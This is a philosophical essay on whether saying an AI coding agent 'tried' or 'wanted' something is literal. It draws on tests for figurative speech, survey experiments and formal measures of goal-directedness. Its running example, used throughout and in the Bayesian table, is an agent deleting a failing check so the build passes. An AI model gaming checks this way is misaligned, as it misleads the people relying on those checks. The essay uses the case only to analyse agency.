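"The volcano tried to destroy the church" is figurative if it means anything. But heating engineers say things like "The thermostat tried to turn the heating on, but the valve was stuck" in earnest, and McCarthy said much the same about the controller in his house. A gardener might say that a sunflower tried to turn but the stake held it back, though other people may hear this as a figure of speech.

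One test is whether we can say that something tried to get a result one way, failed, and then tried another way of getting the same result. "The agent tried to repair the program, couldn't, and deleted the check instead" is a normal report about a coding agent. An ordinary thermostat with a stuck valve has no other way to try. The word "instead" is weak evidence by itself, since lava can also flow down the east side of a mountain instead of the west.

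### Commands and persuasion

Murillo Vargas and Harris (2024), in *Planning and Directing*, start from the view that a command is meant to get the hearer to form an intention. They use this view to explain why "Do your homework! But you might not" sounds so strange, while a command with a fallback, such as "Do your homework or do the dishes", sounds fine.

People often give coding agents instructions with fallbacks, such as "Fix the failing test. If you can't, tell me why." Nobody talks to a thermostat or a detergent this way. A sceptic can reply that "command" has a technical sense in computing, and that ordinary scripts also contain instructions for when a step fails. Giving something instructions therefore doesn't commit us to thinking that it forms intentions.

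Talk of persuasion is harder to dismiss as figurative. Someone who claims to have persuaded a thermostat to come on probably used physical force, such as hitting it. But a programmer can say, "I persuaded the agent to leave the check alone by explaining that it had caught a real fault." This suggests that the content of her explanation changed what the agent did, and that she could have got the same result in other words or another language. It doesn't settle whether the agent accepted a reason or merely responded to the text.

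### Tests for figures of speech

In *A paradox of existence*, Yablo (1998) asks whether talk about numbers and other abstract objects might be a kind of make-believe. He lists features that such talk shares with obvious metaphors, but stresses that none is decisive.

One test is to paraphrase the sentence, since we can often remove a metaphor without losing any of the subject matter. "Her first encounter with the green-eyed monster" becomes "her first time feeling jealous", and the monster disappears. If we paraphrase "The volcano destroyed the village" as "The volcano's eruption caused the destruction of the village", nothing disappears. We can remove the goal from "The agent deleted the check to make the build pass" by saying that the agent's output removed a file and the build then passed. But this loses the suggestion that the agent would have tried something else if the file had been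 locked, and adding that suggestion brings back much of the goal.

The test is unreliable in the other direction, because some metaphors have no obvious paraphrase. Yablo doubts that we could name a literal property shared by all the clouds we call angry, or by all the computer code we call viruses. So if an agent is hard to describe without mentioning goals, that doesn't prove that talk of its goals is literal.

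Another test joins two subjects or objects under one verb. "He lost his keys and his temper" is funny because "lost" is used in two senses. "The clerk and the engine both refused to cooperate" is funny for the same reason. "The engineer and the agent both deleted files" isn't funny, and neither is "The arsonist and the volcano both destroyed houses". "The engineer and the agent both wanted the build to pass" is less clear. Many programmers would accept it, but a sceptic may find it slightly forced.

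We can also ask speakers whether they meant what they said literally. A speaker will at once take back the claim that a volcano was angry, but not the claim that it destroyed a village, although she may think we are asking whether every house is gone. Similarly, a programmer who says that an AI agent deleted a file will stand by "deleted" and point to the missing file, but she may hesitate if we ask whether the agent *literally* wanted a passing build.

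Yablo explains this sort of hesitation well. People are often surer that a sentence is getting at something true than that it is true as it stands. His example is "Nixon had a stunted superego". If Freud was right about the mind, the speaker meant it literally. If not, the speaker meant roughly that Nixon had trouble telling when an action was morally wrong. Similarly, if agents can want things, the programmer may mean that the agent wanted a pass. If they can't, she may mean that it would have kept looking for ways to get one. Either way, she has said something about the agent that would be false of a volcano.

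### Silly questions

Yablo also observes that metaphors invite silly questions. If you tell me that I have risen in your esteem, I can ask by how many inches. If you say that the average star has 2.4 planets, I can ask where that star is. These questions are silly because I would be taking seriously a part of the picture that you were using only to make a point.

One test is whether it makes sense to ask if something considered an alternative. It is silly to ask whether a volcano considered sparing a church. But if a coding agent deletes a check, a programmer might sensibly ask whether it considered fixing the code instead, even if the answer is no. She can look in the log, though it may be incomplete, to see whether the agent drafted a repair, tested it and dropped it, or went straight to the deletion.

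The question "Was it ashamed when the programmer found out?" does sound silly, at least to most people who work with these systems. But the same speaker may treat "ashamed" as a joke and mean "considered" literally, so the sceptic can't infer from one silly question that all such talk is figurative.

A fictionalist can reply that "Did Hamlet consider killing Claudius while he was praying?" is also a sensible question with a definite answer, although Hamlet never existed. A detailed story supports many such questions. But we answer the question about Hamlet by reading the play, and if Shakespeare didn't settle a point, there is nothing further to find out. If the log doesn't show whether the agent could have repaired the program, the programmer can investigate further by restoring the check and running the task again.

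Literal talk can raise silly questions too. "The meeting is on Tuesday" is literal, but it would be silly to ask how much Tuesday weighs. The test works best as a comparison, and here the questions are silly when asked about the volcano but sensible when asked about the coding agent.

### How the six cases compare

In the table, "odd" means hearers would be puzzled or take the sentence as a joke, and "false" means they would understand it and reject it. Dowty's list is not in the table because it rates verbs, not their subjects.

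| Test | Volcano | Detergent | Scarecrow | Sunflower | Thermostat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What X did was ..." | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| "X did it in order to ..." | False | Odd | Odd | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| "X did it deliberately." | False | False | False | False | False | Disputed |
| "X tried to, but failed." | Odd | Odd | Odd | Borderline | Normal | Normal |
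| "That failed, so X tried another way instead." | Odd | Odd | Odd | Odd | False | Normal |
| "Someone persuaded X to do it." | False | Odd | Odd | Odd | Odd | Normal |
| "A person and X both did it." | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| "Yes, X literally did it." | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| "Did X consider doing something else?" | Silly | Silly | Silly | Silly | Silly | Sensible |

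The rows where every case passes test only plain verbs, such as "destroyed" and "deleted". They support the view that "The volcano destroyed the village" is literal, which counts against premise 2. The rows that mention aims, attempts and alternatives count against premise 1, because people don't talk about coding agents as they talk about volcanoes. The thermostat remains the sceptic's best comparison, but it fails the test about trying another way.

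### What the tests leave open

Some of these verdicts may reflect only habit. Heating engineers may say that a thermostat "tried" because the word is short and everyone knows what they mean. Grammar may also encourage us to see agents. *Thematic role properties of subjects and objects* (2006) reports that participants rated the subjects of ordinary sentences as more agent-like than the objects. It also tests whether people can infer such properties from grammar alone, using nonsense sentences such as "The rom mecked the zarg". If they can, making "the agent" the subject of a sentence is enough to make the system seem more agent-like.

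Languages also differ in whether their grammar marks control. Ježek describes Tsova-Tush, a language of the Caucasus, in which the same verb means "slide" or "slip" depending on whether the subject's ending marks it as in control. A Tsova-Tush speaker may therefore have to choose whether to describe a robot that fell as in control, which an English speaker can leave open. Bohnemeyer (2019), in *Agentivity*, describes studies of how agency affects grammar in different languages. The studies used 43 video clips of everyday events to compare people who cause something on purpose, people who cause it by accident, and natural forces. A coding agent doesn't clearly belong in any of these groups, and Ježek knows of no standard list of grammatical roles that includes an artificial agent.

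The tests also can't show how people ought to talk. In *Hermeneutic Fictionalism*, Stanley calls proposals to revise a way of talking "revolutionary", as opposed to claims about what people already mean by it. Fisher's proposal to put "according to the fiction" in front of every statement about AI agents looks revolutionary, so evidence that programmers now speak literally doesn't count against it.

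### Meaning it literally and being wrong

Programmers could mean "The agent deleted the check to make the build pass" literally and still be wrong. Suppose a villager believes that a god lives in the mountain, and says that the volcano destroyed the village because it was angry. She means this literally, and it is false. A journalist who writes about "the angry volcano" is using a metaphor, and telling her that volcanoes have no feelings would miss the point. A sentence can also be both figurative and literally true, as in "No man is an island."

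The tests in this section are evidence of what a speaker is claiming, and so of whether she means her sentence literally. They show what would have to be true of the agent for her to be right, but not whether it is true. If the agent was only clearing out old files, the programmer who said it was trying to get a pass was mistaken, even though her sentence passed nearly every test in the table.

A sceptic who accepts these results can therefore still hold that AI systems have no goals, but should compare the programmer with the villager rather than with the journalist. The sceptic can test this comparison by checking whether the villager's and the programmer's expectations are correct. The villager expects offerings to calm the mountain, but they make no difference to the eruptions. The programmer expects the agent to look for another way to get a pass if she locks the file, which she can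 test by locking it.

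## Experiments on what people mean when they say an AI did something

When we test a sentence by whether it sounds normal or silly, the result depends on who is judging. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have put similar sentences to hundreds of people at a time. They have mostly asked about words for states of mind, such as "knew" and "wanted". This focus suits the dispute, because plain verbs like "delete" can be literally true even of things without minds.

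### Knowing and "knowing"

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reports the experiment that bears most directly on the objection. Stuart and Kneer recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 513 who paid attention and did not rush. Each person read one of twelve versions of a short story. In every version, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The versions differed in whether Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence that "can make its own decisions", whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether anyone fell ill.

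Participants used seven-point scales to rate how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how strongly they agreed that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater and that he wanted to. They then reread the story and rated four more statements on a single screen: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" he would (in quotation marks), that he had information that he would, and that he was aware that he would.

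In an earlier version of the paper, Stuart and Kneer predicted that people would hedge about the robot. Someone might first agree that it knew, but admit when pressed that it knew only metaphorically or merely had some information. Contrary to this prediction, ratings of knowledge and desire did not differ significantly overall between the employee, the company and the robot. In stories where Jarvis knew, average agreement that he knew was above the scale's midpoint for all three. Average agreement that he wanted to pollute the groundwater was below the midpoint for all three, even when he had polluted it knowingly.

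The choice between the four wordings made little difference, and its effect did not vary significantly with the kind of agent (p = 0.39, where the usual threshold is 0.05). Stuart and Kneer conclude that people mean it literally when they say a robot knows something, but they think people are mistaken. In their view, people correctly see that such a robot is directed toward goals, but then credit it with a mind it doesn't have.

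Participants showed one small sign of hedging. When people fell ill, they credited the robot with less knowledge than the employee, although both knew about the pollution in the story. There was no such difference when nobody fell ill. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after a disaster people look for a human who can answer for it. The evidence for this pattern is weak, because the interaction between the kind of agent and the outcome was not significant in the overall analysis of the knowledge ratings.

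### Did anyone notice the inverted commas?

Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, sum up this result by saying that participants "mostly refused" to downgrade the robot's knowledge to the metaphorical kind. The ratings can't show this, because participants rated each statement separately and could agree both that Jarvis knew and that he "knew". Since they never had to choose between the two, the ratings don't give a percentage of people who refused.

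The versions about the human employee also check the method. If inverted commas mean "not really", people who had just read that the employee knew should have agreed that he knew and disagreed that he "knew". But the inverted commas made about as little difference for the employee as for the robot. Many participants probably ignored them or took them for emphasis, which would have been natural, since the survey printed the key words in bold. If so, the experiment didn't give those participants an option they recognised as metaphorical.

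Ratings of the two statements had a correlation of 0.97 out of a possible 1, but this is weak evidence that people see no difference between a robot's knowing and its "knowing", because the design would have produced a high correlation anyway. Jarvis knew in half the versions and didn't in the other half, so ratings of any two statements about his knowledge would have tended to rise and fall together. Even "had information" had a correlation of 0.90 with "knew".

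Participants may also have accepted the experimenters' wording. Half of them had read "Jarvis knows this" shortly before they rated whether Jarvis knew. A fictionalist can say that participants were only reporting what was true in the story, as people do when they say what Hamlet knew.

The ratings of desire avoid this problem, because the story left open what Jarvis wanted. But people may have given the employee and the robot similar ratings for different reasons. They may have doubted that the employee wanted to pollute the groundwater because he was only trying to grow potatoes, and doubted that the robot wanted to because they thought robots don't want anything.

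### What the fertiliser robot could understand

Kneer and Stuart ran a second experiment, with 347 participants, in which Jarvis was always a robot. It was always aware of a 20 percent chance that the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater, and used it anyway. The simplest version of Jarvis had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. A more sophisticated version also had the concepts of pollution and human health, could hold a conversation, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most sophisticated version also had something like emotions, and had learned "distress", for example, by associating it with a low battery.

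Participants were much less willing to say that the simplest robot knew it was putting people's health at risk than to say this of the other two robots, whose ratings did not differ significantly. Sophistication accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in these ratings, leaving aside variation due to whether anyone was harmed. It also affected blame, though less strongly.

This partly answers the worry that participants merely repeat what they have read. They didn't say that a robot "knew" when it had no concept of what was at stake, so a sceptic can't claim that people apply such words to machines indiscriminately. But people also use metaphors selectively (they wouldn't call a timid man a wolf), so being selective doesn't show that they mean the words literally.

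Participants' judgments of how wrong it was for Jarvis to use the fertiliser did not depend significantly on the robot's sophistication. Kneer and Stuart find this curious because only actions, not mere events, can be wrong. Participants seem to have regarded even the simplest robot as enough of an agent to do something wrong, but not enough of one to know the risk or deserve much blame. That would fit the idea of minimal agency. However, some may have meant only that it was bad for anyone or anything to use that fertiliser, in which case their answers would not be evidence about the robot.

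### What corporations want

People also say that companies want things, but they may not mean that a company has a mind. According to Sytsma and Machery, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found that people were unwilling to attribute conscious feelings to a corporation called Acme. People are more willing to attribute thoughts to groups, and some philosophers inferred from this difference that ordinary people believe something can think without having the right kind of body for feeling.

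Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, object that this inference depends on how participants understood the sentences. They present evidence that people generally interpret statements about what a group thinks as statements about its members. "The company wants a tax cut" would then be like "The family has flu", which is true because its members have flu.

This doesn't make the sentence figurative. In *Genuinely collective emotions*, Huebner describes unpublished data from Arico and colleagues, who asked people to sort sentences into figurative ones, such as "Einstein was an egghead", and literal ones, such as "Carpenters build houses". People tended to classify "Some corporations want tax cuts" as literally true. If Phelan and colleagues are also right, a speaker can mean such a sentence literally without meaning that the corporation itself has a desire.

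*The Group Knobe Effect* disputes their account. It starts from the finding that people are more willing to blame someone for a bad side effect than to praise someone for a good one. The same asymmetry appeared for groups, even when participants ascribed the intention to the group itself rather than to its individual members.

The disagreement matters for Stuart and Kneer's results because participants may have rated the employee, the company and the robot similarly while meaning different things. They may have thought that the company knew because somebody on its staff did. When people say "The AI knew that the drug was dangerous", some may mean that its makers knew, or that its data contained the fact.

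### People's own explanations

Researchers can ask people to explain behaviour in their own words instead of giving them the wording. De Graaf and Malle (2019) did this in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, comparing explanations of human and robot behaviours that were equally surprising, intentional and desirable. According to Stuart and Kneer's summary, participants spontaneously explained both in terms of beliefs and desires, but they mentioned needs or wants less often for robots than for humans.

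If the same is true of coding agents, people will say "It thought the check was out of date" more readily than "It wanted the build to pass". A sceptic could take this as a sign that speakers are reluctant to ascribe goals. But the reluctance was only partial, and people can ascribe a goal without the word "want", by saying that the agent deleted the check to make the build pass.

Other experiments that Stuart and Kneer describe had mixed results. Kneer found that people were as willing to say that a robot lied and intended to deceive as to say this of a human. Jaime Banks found that people ascribed mental states equally to robots and humans that behaved the same way and gave the same social cues. But when Banks asked participants directly whether a particular robot had a mind, about 60 percent said no.

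A sceptic would expect that last result if people talk as though robots had beliefs but take it back when asked seriously. But "having a mind" also suggests consciousness and an inner life, and people may think a robot can believe there is a box on the table without having either. To decide between these explanations, a researcher would have to ask the same people whether the robot *really* believed it.

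### How companies describe their products

Technology companies often make an AI system the subject of an active verb. Google, for example, has announced that its model Gemini can "understand, explain and generate high-quality code". In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) tested how such language affects readers. They analysed answers from 122 students at the University of South Carolina, who read that a chatbot called Dr. A.I. had recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold, and that several people had gone to hospital and one had died.

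In one version, Dr. A.I. "tried" to give accurate advice based on what it "knew", and "made an error". In the other, a company had designed it to give accurate advice using the company's data, and it generated a dangerous recommendation. Students rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients on a scale up to 100.

On average, students held the AI almost equally responsible in both versions (49.9 when the story described it as an agent and 49.1 when it described it as an instrument). The wording mattered only in combination with students' experience of AI (p = 0.032). Those with less experience held the AI more responsible in the agent version, while those with more experience tended to hold it less responsible in that version. In Petersen and Almor's statistical model, the agent wording also reduced the company's responsibility, although the raw average was slightly higher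 with that wording (72 against 69).

The averages don't show how much the students disagreed about the AI. The most common ratings were 0 (no responsibility), 50 and 100 (full responsibility). Few knew much about AI, and the median student rated their own experience at 10 out of 100. The two versions also differed in more than grammar, because "tried" and "knew" ascribe a goal and a state of mind that "designed" and "generated" do not.

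Even a large effect would not show that readers took the agent wording literally. Petersen and Almor point out that similar wording made people in earlier studies hold radon gas more responsible for harm, and presumably nobody thinks radon has intentions. They argue that AI is different because the effect changed with readers' experience, whereas a purely grammatical effect should be the same for all readers. That is some evidence that inexperienced readers thought of the AI as humanlike. But a questionnaire measuring how readily people humanise things in general did not help predict the ratings.

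Results from similar studies are mixed. Petersen and Almor describe an experiment in which factory workers found a robot more humanlike when they read that "Paul waits patiently" than when they read that someone had switched "UR-5" to idle mode. The same researchers did not find this effect among technology students. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* reports a clearer effect. Participants who read about an AI artist found the system more humanlike, and gave it more responsibility for the work, than participants who read about a tool that a human artist used.

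*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) examines how messages like those in the media affect people's beliefs about whether language models can have intentions, remember things or feel tired. It also notes that people have trouble accurately reporting their beliefs about AI. If a short message can change what people say about a model's mind, the story at the start of an experiment can too. Stuart and Kneer's participants might have answered differently about a robot with no name and no power to "make its own decisions".

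In Petersen and Almor's sample, students with more experience of AI held it less responsible. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a survey by Colombatto and Fleming, published in 2024, in which a majority of a representative American sample attributed some degree of conscious or other mental experience to ChatGPT. People who used it more often attributed more. The findings are compatible, because responsibility and mental experience are different things, but together they make it hard to dismiss talk of AI systems doing things as a beginner's mistake.

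### Meanings that the questions leave out

In *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness*, Datteri (2025) says that few researchers who study how people treat robots have set out to ask whether people believe that robots' minds exist. An earlier draft of the paper distinguishes several attitudes a person might have when ascribing a mental state to a robot. These attitudes apply to the sentence "The agent knew that the check was correct" as follows.

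| Attitude | What the speaker thinks | "Knew", or "knew" in inverted commas? |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | The agent really did know it. | Knew |
| Reductionist | Something non-mental, such as stored data, makes the sentence true. | Either |
| Fictionalist | The agent knew it within a story people tell about the agent. | Either |
| Agnostic | The speaker has no opinion on whether it really knew. | Either |
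| Eliminativist | The agent has no mental states. | "Knew", or neither |
| Instrumentalist | Supposing that it knew helps to predict what it does. | Either |

The third column is a guess about how each speaker would answer, but it shows why a choice between two wordings can't identify what someone means. Experiments that ask people to sort sentences into literal and figurative have a particular problem with the reductionist, who thinks the sentence is true as it stands but isn't made true by a state of mind. The reductionist might therefore sort it as literal and still agree with much of what the sceptic says.

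Datteri separates the instrumentalist from the others because people can accept a statement for some purpose without believing it, as when they grant a premise for the sake of argument. Participants in an experiment may do the same when they agree with a statement about Jarvis. Datteri also argues that ascribing a mental state to a robot does not consist in ticking a sentence on a questionnaire, so researchers need to find out what else the participant believes.

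A better experiment would first check that participants read inverted commas as intended, perhaps with a sentence about a man who "forgot" a dentist's appointment he was dreading. It would then show them the log of a real coding agent, ask them to describe what happened in their own words, and ask what they would expect the agent to do if the file were locked. Someone who says the agent wanted a passing build but has no particular expectation about what it would do is probably not attributing a goal to it.

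Such an experiment should include programmers and AI researchers, who talk about these systems every day. *Guilty Artificial Minds*, published a year before ChatGPT's release, suggests that some of its participants may have been imagining futuristic robots. According to *Deflating Deflationism*, there is no known systematic study of what scientists mean when they write that language models believe or know things. It recommends taking these scientists literally unless someone offers a more plausible account of what they mean.

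### From what people mean to what is true

Many Americans attribute some mental experience to ChatGPT, and without being prompted, people explain robots' behaviour by beliefs and desires. These findings count against the view that everybody already knows talk of AI systems doing things is just a manner of speaking. But they don't show that all or most speakers mean every such sentence literally. The one experiment that gave people a metaphorical alternative probably didn't make clear what that alternative was.

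How people use a word is good evidence of what it means, but these studies offer little evidence about plain verbs like "delete". The experimenters wrote that Jarvis "uses" the fertiliser and that Dr. A.I. "recommended" a cure, but they didn't ask participants whether the systems had literally done these things.

Even if every programmer in a survey meant literally that a particular agent has a goal, they could all be wrong, like the villager who believes her mountain is angry. Stuart and Kneer acknowledge that people who blame machines may likewise be mistaken. Huebner thinks that everyday judgments about minds probably reveal more about ideology than about what exists. Huebner and colleagues found that people's willingness to ascribe mental states to groups differed between East Asian and Western settings, but whether a corporation has a mind presumably doesn't depend on where the survey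 is done.

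## Tests on behaviour: imitation, prediction and intervention

If everyone who says that an AI system has goals could be mistaken, we need to test the systems as well as the speakers. Researchers have proposed several tests based only on a system's behaviour. In some, they compare its conversation with a person's. In others, they check whether assuming it has a goal predicts its behaviour better than a fixed rule does, or they change the effects of its actions to see whether it adapts.

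### Imitation

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game, now called the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and with a person. If the judge can't tell which is which, the machine passes. Typing keeps the machine's voice and appearance from counting against it.

Wong suggests we can also treat this as a test for agency. Thinking a problem through is something we do, so a system that can think can act, at least mentally. On this view, a chatbot that deserved to pass would be an agent even if it never changed a file.

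In a 2024 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, judges took GPT-4 for a person 54 percent of the time, about as often as if they had been guessing. But they took real people for people 67 percent of the time, so they could still tell the two apart to some extent.

That advantage disappeared in the next round. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had each judge talk to a person and a system at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the human. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that findings of this kind have since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

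Passing the Turing test shows less about agency than Wong suggests, because the test relies on judges who readily see agents where there are none. Early winners of the Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition, used scripted tricks to hide how little of the conversation they could follow. Wong doesn't think ChatGPT depends on such tricks, and keeping up a persona whatever the judge asks may even be evidence of a goal. But the test records only the judge's verdict, and spelling mistakes and slang may be enough to persuade a judge.

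Failing the imitation test proves even less than passing it. A bee would fail, and so would a coding agent that truthfully said it was an AI, but neither failure shows whether the bee or the agent can pursue a goal. Some experts say they can still recognise a language model from its replies. Wong compares this to recognising where a philosopher studied from the way they talk, which is a matter of style. We could devise similar tests for other abilities, for instance by comparing a robot's movements with an insect's, but Wong asks why an agent should have to resemble the agents we already know.

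### Prediction: agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, drop the comparison with people. They turn Dennett's idea that agents are systems we can usefully predict by their goals into a calculation. A "device" is a system we describe by a rule that links inputs to outputs. An "agent" is a system we describe by what it is trying to achieve. Given a record of what the system did, we ask how probable that record would be under each description. If we start with no preference between them, Bayes' rule gives:

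P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Suppose a programmer runs a coding agent five times on a project with a failing check. Each time, the agent can delete the check, edit the program, change a setting or install a missing package, and the programmer sets up the run so that only one of these will produce a passing build. One hypothesis is that the agent pursues a passing build. If so, it has a 0.7 probability of choosing the option that works and a 0.1 probability of choosing each of the others. The rival hypothesis is that the agent follows the rule "if a check fails, delete it". If so, it has a 0.7 probability of deleting the check, and otherwise picks among the other three options at random.

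| Run | What would produce a pass | What the agent does | Probability if it pursues a pass | Probability if it follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deleting the check | Deletes the check | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | Editing the program | Edits the program | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Changing the setting | Changes the setting | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 4 | Installing the package | Installs the package | 0.7 | 0.1 |
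| 5 | Editing the program | Tries to delete the check | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Multiplying down the columns gives 0.02401 for the goal and 0.00049 for the rule. The record is therefore 49 times more probable under the goal than under the rule, so the probability that the agent pursues a pass is 98 percent. The first run, in which it deletes the check, doesn't affect this result because it is equally probable under both hypotheses. The fifth run counts against the goal but doesn't outweigh the three before it.

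A sceptic who began by giving the goal a 1 percent chance, rather than even odds, would give it about 33 percent after these five runs and 96 percent after another five with the same results. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's starting assumptions, and call it a subjective probability.

A sceptic could also propose a longer rule that says to delete the check unless someone has locked it, then install the package if it is missing, and so on. A rule with enough clauses can fit any behaviour, so the most general version of the method gives longer rules less weight at the start, halving the weight for each extra bit needed to state the rule. A rule that takes ten more bits than its rival therefore starts with about a thousandth of its rival's weight.

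This explains how Orseau and colleagues classify some familiar examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws describe it better. A thermostat is a borderline case because the description of it as a device, "heat the room when it is cold", is about as short as the description of its goal, "keep the room near the set temperature". AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, contains a network that can play well without looking ahead. The network's goal can be described in a few words, whereas describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers.

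They tested a simple version of the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description made its path over 900 times more probable than the device description did. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description made its path over 100 million times more probable than the agent description did. The method also worked when the triangle moved inefficiently. The agent description still fit better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

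In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The method classified it as an agent if the calculation allowed the goal to change, and as a device if it didn't. So a low probability of agency may only mean that the researcher left out the right goal. This matters for coding agents, which may be pursuing a goal that nobody has thought to include.

Orseau and colleagues say that we can describe any physical system as either an agent or a device. A system that pursues a goal also links inputs to outputs, and a long enough rule could include all the calculations the system uses to work out what to do. The method therefore doesn't show that agents and devices are different kinds of thing. It measures how well each description explains the behaviour, which is enough to distinguish the coding agent in the table from a falling stone.

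### Measuring how goal-directed something is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. They ask how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Because an agent may be clumsy, they consider every level of success it could have, and for each level they assume that it behaves as randomly as that success allows. They then use whichever of these models predicts the system best:

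score = average of [log(probability the model gives to each choice) − log(1 / number of options)]

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is on the left half the time, and the mouse moves toward it 80 percent of the time. The best model therefore assigns a probability of 0.8 to moving toward the cheese and 0.2 to moving away. Using natural logarithms, its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

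The measure can distinguish a goal from a coincidence only if circumstances vary enough. Suppose we apply the same calculation to a volcano whose lava always flows east. If villages are as often to the west as to the east, supposing that the volcano wants to destroy them doesn't help us predict the flow, and the score is 0. But if the only village we observe lies to the east, the lava hits it every time and the score is 0.69, the same as for the perfect mouse.

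The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. When MacDermott and colleagues had a simulated agent cross a small grid to reach a single goal square, the best possible behaviour scored 37.8. When they widened the goal to three squares, the score fell to 16.8 because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. Similarly, if almost any change to a project would make its build pass, a passing build is little evidence that a coding agent was aiming for one.

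The measure could mislead a careless user in two ways. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because a goal of avoiding cheese predicts its behaviour perfectly. If we let the goal be "to do exactly what it did", any system that behaves predictably gets the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward its own text. For a coding agent, we would have to measure goal-directedness toward something its commands affect, such as whether the build passes.

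### Intervention: what if the action had a different effect?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, an example similar to the lava that always hits the one village. The rock stops the water as well as anything could, but it would be no different if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its price to maximise profit, however, would choose another price if its customers became less willing to pay. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

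They illustrate this with another mouse, which has to cross ice. It ends up on the side it chose 75 percent of the time and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, so a mouse that sets off to the right gets it 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent, of the time. If the experimenter alters the ice so that the mouse slips to the opposite side 75 percent of the time, setting off to the right works only 30 percent of the time, and a mouse that wants cheese should learn to set off to the left.

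The mouse has to be able to find out about the change, for instance over many trials. The experimenter must also check why it responds. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it ended up, moving the cheese should no longer affect its choice. If moving the cheese still did, the cheese may be influencing the mouse in some way unrelated to getting the cheese. Similar experiments can separate ends from means. A mouse that cared only about cheese would stop adjusting to the ice if being on the right no longer affected whether it got cheese.

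We can apply the test to three of the cases as follows.

| Case | What we change | Does it adapt by itself? | Does it adapt if we include its design or training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | Villagers build houses that lava can't damage. | No | No, because it has neither |
| Thermostat | The heater now cools the room. | No | Yes, because its designers would have built it differently |
| Coding agent | A missing check now makes the build fail. | Yes, if it finds out and stops deleting checks | Yes, because training would reward different behaviour |

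A programmer can test the prediction in the third column for the coding agent. She can tell the agent about the new rule, or let it discover the rule from the log after its first deletion. She can also test whether it leaves the check alone when the build passes with the check in place, as it should if it deletes checks only to get a pass.

Kenton and colleagues might disagree with this conclusion, because they say that a system trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once its training has ended and it can no longer adjust. A coding agent's weights are usually fixed too. When the programmer changes the rule, the text the agent receives changes, but any given text would still make the same commands likely.

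But Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents partly because people usually adapt when we tell them in ordinary language that their actions will have different effects. We can tell a coding agent in the same way, although most of the systems Kenton and colleagues had in mind couldn't read a notice. If a person who stops deleting checks after reading a notice has adapted, it is hard to see why a coding agent that does the same hasn't.

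This difficulty comes from the formal version of the test, which separates what happens on one occasion from the standing rules, called mechanisms, that govern every occasion. MacDermott and colleagues object that nothing determines which is which. They show that we can describe the same mouse with or without separate mechanisms, and that the test finds an agent only in the description with separate mechanisms.

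### Should the test include design or training?

Kenton and colleagues regard the thermostat's two results as an insight, because simple systems often get most of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. To explain why there is a device in the hall that keeps the house warm, we have to mention its designers.

But almost any product passes if we include the people who made it. If detergent stopped removing grease, its makers would change the formula, and if crows stopped fearing scarecrows, farmers would try something else. The makers and farmers are clearly agents, but the question was about the detergent and the scarecrow, which do not adapt. The sunflower would also pass if we counted evolution as its design process, since a species harmed by light might eventually evolve to turn away from it.

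Training differs slightly because much of the adjustment happens automatically after developers decide what to reward. If we include training, we can explain how a coding agent came to pursue passing builds. But when we ask whether the agent deleted a check in order to make the build pass, we are asking about the system that ran last night, so we should test that system without retraining it. On this stricter test, the thermostat is more like the volcano than like a coding agent that adapts, which weakens the sceptic's best comparison.

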